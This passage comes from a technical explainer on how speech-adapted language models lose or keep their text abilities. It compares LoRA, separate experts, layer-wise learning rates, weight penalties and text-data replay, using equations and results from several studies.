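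Lou and colleagues compared two versions of the same three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, one with ordinary experts and one with separate speech and text experts plus a shared network that processes every token. The version with separate experts did better on every speech measure, with gains from 7.3% on speech recognition to 21.8% on spoken questions. The comparison covers only speech tasks, so it doesn't show whether separate experts preserve text abilities. *MOSS-Speech*, which separates speech and text by layer, reports that its split improved both speech and text performance.

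DeepTalk's average on twelve text tests fell from 53.1% to 50.2%, a relative loss of about 5%. LUCY, a speech model that also generates speech inside its backbone but has no separate experts, lost 27% relative to its own backbone. Separate experts probably explain part of the difference, but DeepTalk was also trained on nearly 390,000 text examples, most of them mathematical, and the team didn't test the same experts without that data.

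## LoRA and other limits on the size of weight changes

Developers who want to change the backbone's own weights only slightly usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights and adds a trained correction, restricted to low rank, to some of them. Switching the correction off for typed questions restores the original text model. If the correction stays on, the model often loses somewhat less text ability than it would after full fine-tuning, but in several experiments it lost just as much.

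### How LoRA works

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. With LoRA, the output becomes

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those $r$ numbers to the size of the output. The number $r$ is the rank of the correction.

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ contain 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Most software sets $B$ to zero before training, so the model starts out identical to the backbone.

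The scaling factor $\alpha/r$ sets the strength of the correction. If a developer raises the rank without raising $\alpha$, the factor shrinks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank, which keeps the factor at 2. At rank 256, an $\alpha$ of 512 gave much better results on programming problems than an $\alpha$ of 256 or 32, whatever the learning rate. Hsiao and colleagues used rank 64 with an $\alpha$ of 16, a factor of 0.25, and also tried lowering $\alpha$ after training to weaken the correction.

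### Switching LoRA off for text

After training, a developer can fold the correction into the model by replacing $W$ with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. This saves some computation and gives the same outputs as leaving the correction on, but typed questions then go through the changed weights too. If the developer keeps $A$ and $B$ separate, switching them off restores the backbone exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that LoRA protects the saved checkpoint but not the model's behavior while the correction is on.

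Several released speech models use such a switch. *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's models for transcribing and translating English speech, which are built on language models with two and eight billion parameters. LoRA is applied at rank 64 to two of the matrices in each attention layer. If a prompt includes audio, the software activates the encoder, the connector and LoRA. Otherwise it runs the plain text model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the same automatic switch.

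Granite-speech runs the language model twice to answer a spoken question, which takes extra time. It transcribes the question with LoRA on, then answers it from the transcript with LoRA off, so it works as a cascade with only one copy of the language model in memory.

The language model improves the transcripts. In a test with an earlier Granite model, the encoder alone had a word error rate of 14.5% on CommonVoice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Adding the language model lowered the rate to 9.5%.

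NVIDIA's *Canary-Qwen-2.5B* (2025) also has one mode for transcribing and another for text. According to its model card, the model can only transcribe when LoRA is on, and it has no skills such as reasoning. When LoRA is off, it has all the skills of its Qwen3 backbone but can work only from the transcript.

Phi-4-Multimodal answers spoken questions directly, with a LoRA switched on. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers first froze the 3.8-billion-parameter backbone and trained the encoder and connector on about two million hours of transcribed speech. They then trained the connector and a rank-320 LoRA on a range of speech tasks. This LoRA has 460 million parameters, about 12% as many as the backbone. Typed questions use neither this LoRA nor the separate one for images, so the model's text performance is unchanged.

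Phi-4-Multimodal scored lower on spoken questions than its backbone did on written ones. On a spoken, multilingual version of MMLU, it scored 38.5% on average and 54.3% in English. The backbone scored 49.3% on a written multilingual version and 67.3% on the English original. These gaps are only a rough guide, because the written tests came with five worked examples per question and the question sets differ. But bad recordings can't explain the low score, since GPT-4o scored 72.6% on the spoken questions. Microsoft suggests that the speech training favoured conversation over knowledge and reasoning.

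### The argument from important weights

Switching LoRA off doesn't help a model that has to listen and reason at the same time, so LoRA has to protect text ability while it is on. In *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed argument that it does. They adapted Llama models with one and eight billion parameters, using the LLaMA-Omni design, in which a speech encoder and connector feed the backbone. The design adds no speech tokens to the vocabulary, so any change in answers to typed questions must come from changes in the backbone's weights.

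The team estimated the importance of each weight $\theta_i$ as the change in the loss $L$ on a data set $D$ when that weight becomes zero:

$$I_i = \big|L(D,\theta) - L(D,\theta \mid \theta_i = 0)\big| \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

The exact version would require a separate test for every weight. The approximation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the weight's magnitude, and can be computed for all weights in a single pass.

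This estimate identifies weights the model can't work without. When the researchers zeroed the 3% of weights with the highest scores in the larger model, its perplexity on typed questions rose from 3.12 to about 260,000. Zeroing a random 3% raised it to 5.47, and zeroing the lowest-scoring 3% only to 3.19.

The most important weights clustered along certain rows and columns of each matrix. Wang and colleagues infer that the model's language ability has a low-rank structure. LoRA's weight changes also clustered in rows and columns, so they argue that LoRA suits this structure and disturbs it less.

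The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. At rank 1, the entry of $BA$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $b_i a_j$, so a single large $b_i$ or $a_j$ makes a whole row or column stand out, whatever the model was learning. The importance scores tend to cluster in a similar way, because for a single token the slope for each weight is also a product of one number for its row and one for its column. If LoRA did concentrate its changes on the rows and columns that matter most for text, that would be a reason to expect more damage.

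The study's other main finding is that full fine-tuning on speech changed how important each layer's weights were for text. In the smaller backbone, the important weights were originally concentrated in the later middle layers. After fine-tuning, importance peaked in much earlier layers and dropped sharply beyond them. In the larger model, the distribution across layers kept its shape, but importance fell in every layer. The researchers consider this shift the main cause of the lost text ability. With LoRA, the distribution stayed close to the original.

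However, the smaller model had the more severe shift but lost less of its text ability. Full fine-tuning lowered its score by only 0.7 points on typed Llama Questions and 2.4 on typed Web Questions, compared with 4.7 and 3.0 for the larger model. Importance also depends on the slope of the loss function, which tends to flatten as a model fits its training data better, so part of the general fall in importance in the larger model may be harmless. The profile shows that speech training changed the model, but the shift hasn't been shown to cause the forgetting.

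### Slower learning in the important layers

Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy aimed directly at the shift. They kept all the weights trainable but gave the layers that mattered most for text a lower learning rate, which is the setting that controls the size of each update. They multiplied the normal rate for layer $i$ by

$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{I_{\text{layer}}(i) - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

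Here $I_{\text{layer}}(i)$ is the total importance of the layer's weights in the original backbone, and $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest layer totals. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the most important layer learns at 60% of the normal rate and the least important at the full rate.

The table gives the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter model, with written answers throughout.

| Training | Llama Questions, typed (%) | Llama Questions, spoken (%) | Web Questions, typed (%) | Web Questions, spoken (%) |
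|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original backbone) | 84.7 | – | 58.7 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 81.3 | 74.7 | 56.3 | 41.7 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |
| LoRA, rank 24 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 40.1 |

On typed Web Questions, layer-wise learning rates avoided nearly two-thirds of the accuracy loss from full fine-tuning, and LoRA at rank 16 avoided a third. On Llama Questions, each method avoided less than a third. That test has only 300 questions, so LoRA's one-point advantage there amounts to three questions.

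At rank 16, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 4.2 points on spoken Web Questions but by only 1.0 on typed ones. The gap between typed and spoken accuracy was 13.8 points with LoRA, 17.0 with full fine-tuning and 18.0 with layer-wise learning rates. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping text ability is essential for understanding speech, but the method that kept the most text ability on Web Questions did worse on speech than LoRA. In this experiment, LoRA seems to have reduced the speech-text mismatch more than it reduced forgetting.

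It is also unclear whether the layer-wise schedule works because it protects the right layers. The schedule slows training in every layer except the least important one, and slower training alone usually reduces forgetting. The study doesn't compare the schedule with training all layers at the same reduced rate, such as 80% of normal, which would have tested this.

At rank 24, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on both typed tests. It was also less accurate on spoken Web Questions, though slightly more accurate on spoken Llama Questions. The researchers suspect that it overfitted or disturbed the model's original knowledge too much. Either way, the result counts against the argument that low rank protects text abilities. Full fine-tuning can make every change that rank-24 LoRA can and many more, so if limiting the rank protected those abilities, LoRA should have done better on the typed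 tests.

### When LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning

There is good evidence that LoRA can reduce forgetting. *Mellow* (2025), which introduces a small model for reasoning about sound, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a language model with 135 million parameters. The model could still answer questions such as "Who is the president of the United States?" after training with LoRA, but not after full fine-tuning. However, LoRA trained fewer than half a million of the language model's parameters, and the fully fine-tuned version was better at most of the audio tasks.

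Biderman and colleagues compared the methods more thoroughly, though only on text. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming or mathematics, searching for the best learning rate for each method, and then tested its general knowledge and common sense. The table shows the average score on three general tests after training, so a lower score means more forgetting. "Documents" means further pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens, and "instructions" means training on questions with answers.

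| Training data | LoRA rank | After full fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming documents | 256 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Programming instructions | 64 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematical documents | 256 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematical instructions | 256 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA clearly reduced forgetting in programming, but barely in mathematics. It forgot less partly because it learned less. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of the programming problems, compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. But when trained on programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less.

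Other experiments found no benefit from LoRA. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* reports that LoRA at rank 356 protected the larger SmolLM2 model's text abilities no better than full fine-tuning did. The smaller model lost 22.0 points of text accuracy with LoRA at rank 144 and 22.2 points with full fine-tuning, even though it learned speech recognition much less well with LoRA. Its word error rate on clear recordings was 11.3% with LoRA, compared with 2.7% after full fine-tuning.

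In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models to translate between some languages and tested them on others. LoRA had no significant advantage over full fine-tuning, although they used a rank of only 8.

In the tests by Biderman and colleagues, higher ranks generally led to more learning and more forgetting when everything else stayed the same. But rank can't explain the differences between studies. The translation models forgot as much at rank 8 as with full fine-tuning, while the programming model still forgot less than with full fine-tuning at rank 256.

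The learning rate makes it harder to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at rates about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, often between 0.00005 and 0.0005. A study that uses one rate for both methods may therefore set it too low for LoRA or too high for full fine-tuning. The SmolLM2 experiments used a peak rate of 0.0001 for both. That is 20 times the highest rate that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for avoiding forgetting, which may be why full fine-tuning did so much damage. The rate is ordinary for LoRA, so an unusually high setting doesn't explain why LoRA did just as badly.

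New speech tokens are another possible cause of the forgetting, since the SmolLM2 models had them and the Llama models of Wang and colleagues did not. But the SmolLM2 models with inserted layers had the same new tokens and kept most of their text ability. The translation experiments with Qwen and Llama show that LoRA can also fail without new vocabulary. None of these studies trained the same LoRA with and without speech tokens, so the tokens may still have made the forgetting worse. When developers add speech tokens, LoRA is seldom the only change to the model. Hsiao and colleagues, for example, also trained several layers in full, so the forgetting in their model can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

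The training task and the amount of training explain more. SmolLM2 was trained only to transcribe recordings, which never requires the model to recall a fact. The Llama models learned to write answers to spoken questions, so their training kept exercising the skill that the typed tests measured. Biderman and colleagues saw the same pattern when training on text. Models forgot the least when trained on the mathematical documents, which contain a lot of ordinary English, and forgot more when trained on code.

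Liu and Niehues tested how the amount of training affects forgetting. Forgetting was slight with 12,000 sentences per language pair and severe with 1.2 million. Larger models forgot less. The SmolLM2 experiments combined small models, a large amount of speech and a narrow task, the conditions in which LoRA is likely to protect text abilities least.

A good result on speech therefore doesn't show that LoRA has preserved the model's text abilities. *UAF* (2026), which describes a model that handles the listening side of a voice assistant, reports error rates of 0.84% for LoRA and 0.80% for full fine-tuning on a standard Chinese speech recognition test. The paper says LoRA was chosen partly because it "avoids catastrophic forgetting", but it compares the two methods only on speech recognition.

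### What a low rank limits

The equation for LoRA shows why the rank gives so little protection by itself. If $a_k$ is row $k$ of $A$ and $b_k$ is column $k$ of $B$, the correction to the output is

$$\Delta y = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} b_k\,(a_k \cdot x)$$

Each term moves the output in the direction $b_k$, in proportion to the input's component along $a_k$. At rank 16, the correction to a matrix can respond to at most 16 independent directions in the input and can move the output in at most 16. An input at right angles to all of the $a_k$ produces the same output as it did before the correction. If the input has 4,096 dimensions, such inputs form a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions.

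But nothing in speech training keeps text inputs in that safe region. Speech and text go through the same layers, and a model that understands speech well will probably represent a spoken question much like a typed one, so a correction that affects one is likely to affect the other. The rank doesn't limit the size of the correction either, because training can make $a_k$ and $b_k$ any length.

A rank-1 weight change can be enough to change an answer. In the earlier egg example, the backbone gave "six" a probability of 0.8 and "ten" a probability of 0.2. Suppose LoRA adds a rank-1 correction to the output matrix, which computes a score for each word, and the correction lowers the score of "six" by 1.5. The odds of "six" against "ten" fall from 4 to $4e^{-1.5} \approx 0.89$, so "ten" is now the more likely answer. The same correction lowers the score of "six" after every other prompt whose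 internal state points in the direction $a_1$. Palit and colleagues found that a shift in one shared direction was enough to block recall of a whole set of facts.

Restricting LoRA to certain layers has a similar weakness, because later frozen layers still receive altered inputs whenever LoRA is on. *AuRA* (2026) describes a model with LoRA only in its early layers, where it learns to turn sound into something like text. The later layers stay frozen to preserve the backbone's reasoning, but their inputs still change. In the SmolLM2 experiments, adding layers to the lower half of the network damaged text abilities the most.

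To limit the size of the changes, developers can add a penalty to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, uses

$$\Omega(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of a weight, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ (the Fisher information) estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the original task are to that weight. A weight that hardly affects the original task can move a long way at little cost, while an important one is held close to its starting point.

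Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their original values. In the programming tests of Biderman and colleagues, models trained with weight decay lost about as much of their earlier ability as models trained with plain full fine-tuning.

A developer can combine such a penalty with LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that the combination improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting on text tasks, and that using more datasets to represent the original skills reduced forgetting further. The method needs those datasets to identify harmful changes. A developer who has suitable text can also include it in the speech training.

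## Mixing text data into speech training

Replay means mixing text, or data from earlier training stages, into the speech data so that the model keeps its existing abilities. Unlike freezing, replay lets the backbone change, but the training loss rises if the model gets worse at the replayed text. In the most direct comparison of remedies for speech models, adding about one text example for every 200 speech examples prevented most of the forgetting, while two other remedies prevented almost none. Other models have needed far more text, and replay can fail to preserve a behaviour that the text doesn't exercise.

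### What developers replay

The obvious choice is to mix in text that the backbone was originally trained on. Pretraining text, such as web pages and books, gives the model practice at recalling general knowledge and predicting ordinary prose. Instruction data give it practice at behaving as an assistant, including refusing requests if the data contain refusals.

Many developers don't have a model's original training data because companies often release the weights without it. They can instead have the backbone generate replay text by continuing passages or answering prompts. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a text model whose developers had part of the original post-training data and added answers generated by the unmodified model, some with step-by-step reasoning.

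Preference pairs are harder to mix in, because speech training usually uses a next-token loss, which can only train the model to imitate a response. A developer can replay the better response from each pair, but the model gets no signal to avoid the worse one. Using both responses requires a second loss that compares them.

### One text example in 200

Hsiao and colleagues trained the language part of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruct model in three stages: speech recognition, speech synthesis and spoken question answering. At stage $i$, they enlarged the training set $D_i$ with random samples from every earlier dataset:

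$$D_i' = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j=0}^{i-1} \mathrm{Sample}\big(D_j,\; s\,|D_i|\big)$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of examples in the new dataset, $s$ is the sampling ratio, and $D_0$ is a set of typed instructions with answers. The team set $s$ to 0.005, so a stage with 280,000 new examples would receive $0.005 \times 280{,}000 = 1{,}400$ from each earlier dataset. At that size, the first stage would get 1,400 text examples, and the third would get 1,400 each from text, speech recognition and speech synthesis. If all three stages were this size, the model would see at most 4,200 different text examples during its speech training.

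The original Llama training data weren't available, so the team used Magpie-Air, a collection of instructions and answers generated by Llama 3 8B, a model closely related to the backbone.

They compared replay with two remedies that need no extra training. One was merging, which averages the weights of the original model and the models saved after each stage. The other weakened the LoRA correction after training by lowering its scaling factor $\alpha$ from 16 to 15 or 14. The table shows accuracy on Llama Questions and the share of typed IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

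| Training | Typed question, text answer (%) | Spoken question, text answer (%) | Spoken question, spoken answer (%) | IFEval, typed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original backbone) | 70.0 | – | – | 67.1 |
| No remedy | 14.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Merging (weighted average) | 19.3 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Weaker LoRA (α = 14) | 16.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 50.3 | 28.7 | 47.5 |
| Replay and merging | 68.0 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 50.3 |
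| Replay and weaker LoRA (α = 14) | 68.7 | 50.7 | 28.7 | 49.0 |

Replay kept 95% of the original accuracy on Llama Questions and 71% of the original IFEval score. On typed TriviaQA, the model scored 78.9% before speech training, 6.0% after speech training with no remedy, and 66.4% after speech training with replay.

A few thousand general instructions can't contain the answers to thousands of trivia questions, so replay must have worked mostly by keeping existing knowledge usable. This fits Palit and colleagues' finding that a shift in one shared direction can block recall of many facts at once. A small sample of text is enough to reveal such a shift, and training can then correct it.

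The comparison was less fair to the other two remedies than to replay. The weighted average gave 90% of the weight to the final model and only 2% to the original, so it was a weak test of merging. Lowering $\alpha$ to 14 weakens the LoRA correction by only 12.5% and does not affect the layers that the team trained in full. Replay clearly works better than no remedy, but stronger settings might have helped the alternatives.

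### Where the damage occurred

Hsiao and colleagues tested the model on typed questions and instructions after each training stage. Without replay, scores fell most during the speech synthesis stage. The recognition and synthesis stages used the same 960 hours of audiobook recordings, so a change of subject matter can't explain the difference. In the synthesis stage, the model had to produce speech tokens for the first time, alternating them with words, which probably caused the large drop. But synthesis always came second, and a different order might have given a different result.

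Question-answering accuracy recovered slightly in the third stage, when the model had to write a transcript and a text answer before speaking. The researchers suggest that this written text helped it recall some of its knowledge.

The recovery was small, even though the third stage also used questions and answers from Magpie-Air, in spoken form with transcripts. Even without replay, the model saw a great deal of this material in writing, but the prompts were always spoken. Practice at writing answers did little to help it answer typed questions. The replayed examples seem to have helped by providing practice with typed prompts.

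### Why text replay improves answers to speech

Replaying text data during speech training raised accuracy on spoken Llama Questions from 7.3% to 50.3%. The model writes its answer as text before speaking it, so damage to its text abilities also makes its spoken answers worse.

Replay may also help the model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), a study of text models, mixing in generic web text lowered the loss on the new data. The benefit was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematical text or 1.09 times as much code. Similarly, when Du and colleagues removed the text section from their speech pretraining data, the model became significantly worse at understanding and generating speech.

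Replay didn't remove the speech-text mismatch. Hsiao and colleagues' model answered 66.4% of typed TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 25.2% when the questions were spoken and 11.1% when the answers were spoken too. Some of this drop must come from mishearing names, but the study didn't include a cascade for comparison, so it's unclear how much.

Adding merging to replay made the mismatch worse. The weighted average raised typed accuracy slightly on all three question sets, but it cut speech-to-speech accuracy from 28.7% to 16.7% on Llama Questions, from 9.1% to 3.6% on Web Questions and from 11.1% to 5.2% on TriviaQA. Two other, more elaborate merging methods also lowered every speech score. Moving the weights even slightly back towards those of the earlier models evidently undid some of the speech training.

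Weakening LoRA after replay was safer. At $\alpha = 14$, speech-to-speech accuracy was unchanged on two question sets and fell from 9.1% to 6.9% on the third. The gains were also small, with accuracy on typed Llama Questions rising from 66.3% to 68.7%, or seven more correct answers.

### VoiceTextBlender and the backbone's own tuning data

A developer who has the backbone's instruction data can replay that same data during speech training. Peng, Puvvada and colleagues (2024) had this data for *VoiceTextBlender* because they did the instruction tuning themselves. They tuned the base version of Gemma, a text model with 2.5 billion parameters, on 94,000 typed conversations. They then added a speech encoder and a connector and trained everything in a single stage, with LoRA at rank 32 on the backbone.

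The same 94,000 conversations made up 15% of the training mix. Speech recognition and translation made up 76%, and questions about recordings 4%. The remaining 6% was typed instructions with some sentences converted to speech by a synthesiser, so a user's request could begin as text and continue as speech, or be entirely spoken.

The table compares this joint training with three versions trained without plain text. The two-stage version was trained first with a frozen backbone and then briefly with LoRA.

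| Training | GSM8K, typed (%) | IFEval, typed (%) | BBH, typed (%) | MMLU, typed (%) | IFEval, spoken (%) | English word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tuned backbone) | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Speech and text, LoRA | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| Speech only, LoRA | 2.4 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 18.1 | 7.8 |
| Speech only, frozen backbone | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
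| Speech only, two stages | 6.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 13.5 | 8.9 |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks. Without text in the training data, the LoRA version lost nearly all its ability on both and fell to the level of guessing on MMLU. With text, the average over the four typed tests was 27.7%, compared with 28.6% for the backbone. The largest loss was 3.2 points, on BBH.

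Adding text data did almost no harm to the model's speech performance. Word error rates in English, German, Spanish and French differed by less than 0.2 points between the joint and speech-only versions, and the joint version followed spoken instructions slightly better. It also scored about the same on AIR-Bench (6.31 against 6.26), a conversation test that includes questions about emotion and the speaker's identity. Qwen2-Audio scored 7.24 on that test. Peng and colleagues say their model scored lower because it lacked training data about such attributes. The similar scores of their two versions support this explanation, since removing the text data didn't improve the result.

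Joint training may combine skills as well as preserve them. Peng and colleagues trained a model on multi-turn text but only single-turn speech, yet it could hold multi-turn conversations that mixed speech and text. They show this only with examples and give no success rate.

These results are close to a best case for replay. The replayed text was the backbone's own tuning data. The backbone's original MMLU score was only about 10 points above guessing, so the test could not have shown much loss of advanced knowledge. The model also answers in text, so it never has to produce speech tokens, the task that did the most damage in the experiment by Hsiao and colleagues.

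### Hello-Chat and text in every phase

*Hello-Chat* (2026) describes a social voice assistant built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose developers used much more text. They froze the backbone in the first phase, so its text abilities needed no protection. In the second, they trained all the weights on 144 billion text tokens and 144 billion audio tokens. In the third, they combined 12.8 billion tokens of text instructions with 320,000 hours of audio tasks (about 14.4 billion audio tokens). They used 12 million text examples and 6 million dialogues in post-training, and kept the same mix in a final phase that trained the backbone and speech generator together.

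The developers also distilled from the original Qwen model, using text instructions converted to synthetic speech as input. Distillation complements text replay because it acts more directly on mismatch, whereas replay acts more directly on forgetting.

The resulting model, Hello-Chat, named emotions correctly in 82.4% of test recordings, behind only Qwen3-Omni among the eight models compared. In another test, models were given a written instruction to answer "yes" whatever the recording contained. Hello-Chat complied every time, while Kimi-Audio did so in 22% of cases. A model can evidently still learn about sound when at least half of its training mix is text. However, the evaluation includes no benchmarks with typed input and no version of the model trained without the text, so it doesn't measure how much text ability the mixing preserved.

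### Replay without the original data

Developers who don't have the original data can use the backbone as a substitute for them, because a language model is itself a description of the text it learned from. In the earlier egg example, the backbone gave "six" a probability of 0.8 and "ten" a probability of 0.2. If it completes that sentence many times, about 80% of the completions will contain "six". Training on them gives an average loss of

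$$-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the adapted model's probability for "six". The loss is lowest at $p = 0.8$, the backbone's own value. So if speech training has moved $p$ to 0.5, these samples pull it back up. A cookbook that always recommends ten minutes would push it down towards zero.

The same holds for whole passages. If $Q_\phi$ is the original backbone and $P_\theta$ is the adapted model, then

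$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\phi}\big[-\ln P_\theta(x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\phi \,\|\, P_\theta\big) + H(Q_\phi)$$

The left side is the average next-token loss on text $x$ that the backbone generates. The entropy $H(Q_\phi)$ depends only on the backbone, so reducing this loss reduces the divergence. The divergence is forgetting as defined earlier, measured on the backbone's own text. A developer can also compute it directly by running both models on the same text. This takes more compute but gives a less noisy signal, because it uses the backbone's probabilities for every possible next token instead of one sampled token.

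In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on text models. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruct model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document. It produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including the opening of a medical study and some Python code.

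Penalising the divergence between the two models' predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting. The penalty worked just as well on text from the public training data of Olmo 3, a different model. But ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model then had to learn a new distribution of text as well as the new task. A developer who has only someone else's text should therefore use it with the divergence penalty, or have the backbone write new answers to the prompts.

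Speech models can benefit from the same kind of anchor. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) introduces Diffuplex, a voice model trained with a frozen copy of its text model as a teacher. It scored 84.1 on spoken VoiceBench, compared with 90.1 on typed input. The spoken score fell to 66.1 without the teacher and to 64.7 with the backbone frozen, so in this experiment, understanding speech well required both training the backbone and limiting how much it changed.

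A model's capacity limits how well replay can work, whatever text is used, because a model that is nearly full has to overwrite something to learn anything new. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million parameters on English for either 20 or 17,000 tokens per parameter and then taught it Spanish. With replay, the lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one had to trade some ability in one language for ability in the other. Developers often train small models for phones for a very long time, so those backbones may have the least room for speech. However, the experiment used tiny models, and nobody has measured how close a typical speech backbone is to this limit.

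### How much text to mix in

The published ratios are difficult to compare because some count examples and others count tokens.

| Model | Share of text | Effect on typed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 model of Hsiao and colleagues | about 0.5% of examples | Llama Questions 70.0% to 66.3%, IFEval 67.1% to 47.5% |
| VoiceTextBlender | 15% of the sampling mix | average of four tests 28.6% to 27.7% |
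| GLM-4-Voice | 30% of pretraining tokens | average of six tests 83.5% to 69.9% |
| Hello-Chat | 50% of tokens in the largest phase | not reported |

GLM-4-Voice trained on a far larger share of text than Hsiao and colleagues used, but still lost 13.6 points. It also trained on about 700 billion tokens of other data, and the loss may partly reflect its later assistant training. The same share of text may therefore protect text abilities better in one model than in another.

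In *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared different shares of text data within one system. Their model, Audex, is built on a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA text model and can understand and generate speech and other sounds. They had access to the text model's own instruction data and replayed it throughout training. While they taught Audex to generate sound, 59% of the tokens came from text examples, and the model kept its text abilities. The next phase added transcription, translation and questions about audio. With a similar text share of 56%, scores on text tests fell considerably, so they raised the share to 69%.

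They attribute this to the new tasks' written answers. Generating sound mainly trains the model to predict audio tokens, while transcribing recordings and answering questions about them changes how it writes. The replayed text then competes with these written answers, many of which are short and simple.

When the team combined all the tasks in one phase with 75% text, text scores collapsed a little over halfway through training. They collapsed again when the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with different random seeds. With 88% text, the scores fell mildly or not at all.

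More text didn't always help, however. In an early phase, the team trained the connector and the vectors for the new audio tokens. When they kept the vectors for ordinary text tokens frozen, accuracy on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) was 78.9%. When they trained those vectors too, with text in the mix, accuracy was 71.2%, and raising the share of text lowered it further, to 59.7%. The learning rate in this phase was 100 times the peak rate in later ones, which may be why training on text reduced accuracy.

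Experiments on text models also suggest that the right ratio depends on how fast the model is changing. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), nine-billion-parameter models learned to reason and were then trained on other material. Replaying two old examples in every batch of 32, or 6.25%, prevented a collapse in reasoning during mild further training. At three times the learning rate, the same amount of replay only reduced the damage. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of factual knowledge. With the same number of replayed tokens, covering a wider range of facts noticeably reduced forgetting.

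The main drawback of mixing in text is the extra computation. If text makes up a share $\rho$ of the tokens and the amount of speech data is fixed, training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many tokens as it would without text. A text share of 15% increases the token total by 18%, 50% doubles it, 69% multiplies it by 3.2, and 88% multiplies it by 8.3.

If the total amount of training data is fixed instead, adding text means using less speech. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, measured this trade-off with small models of 150 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. They varied the share of text-only data from 0% to 50%. Predictions of text improved sharply with the first 2.5% and kept improving after that. Predictions of audio were unaffected up to 5% and then got worse, so the team chose 5%. These models started from random weights,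 so they had no existing text abilities to lose. A developer adapting a finished text model would probably want a larger share of text to preserve the abilities it already has.

*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) reports a much higher best ratio of text to speech, at two text tokens for every speech token. Using equal amounts of text and speech instead left the proposed model's accuracy on the spoken version of HellaSwag about the same (41.3% and 41.2%) but lowered its accuracy on the text version from 49.7% to 47.2%. The two studies used different speech tokens and different measures, so neither ratio is a general rule.

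### What the text leaves out

A replay mix can preserve a model's average scores but fail to preserve particular abilities. In *Is Text All You Need?*, a Qwen2.5 instruct model kept its GSM8K score of 69.5% after speech adaptation. The training data included GSM8K problems, so the score can't be used to detect a loss on unfamiliar problems. On IFEval, the share of individual instructions that the model followed fell by 10.9 points. A developer who replays a benchmark's training questions and then reports the benchmark score will tend to overestimate how much of its ability the model has kept.

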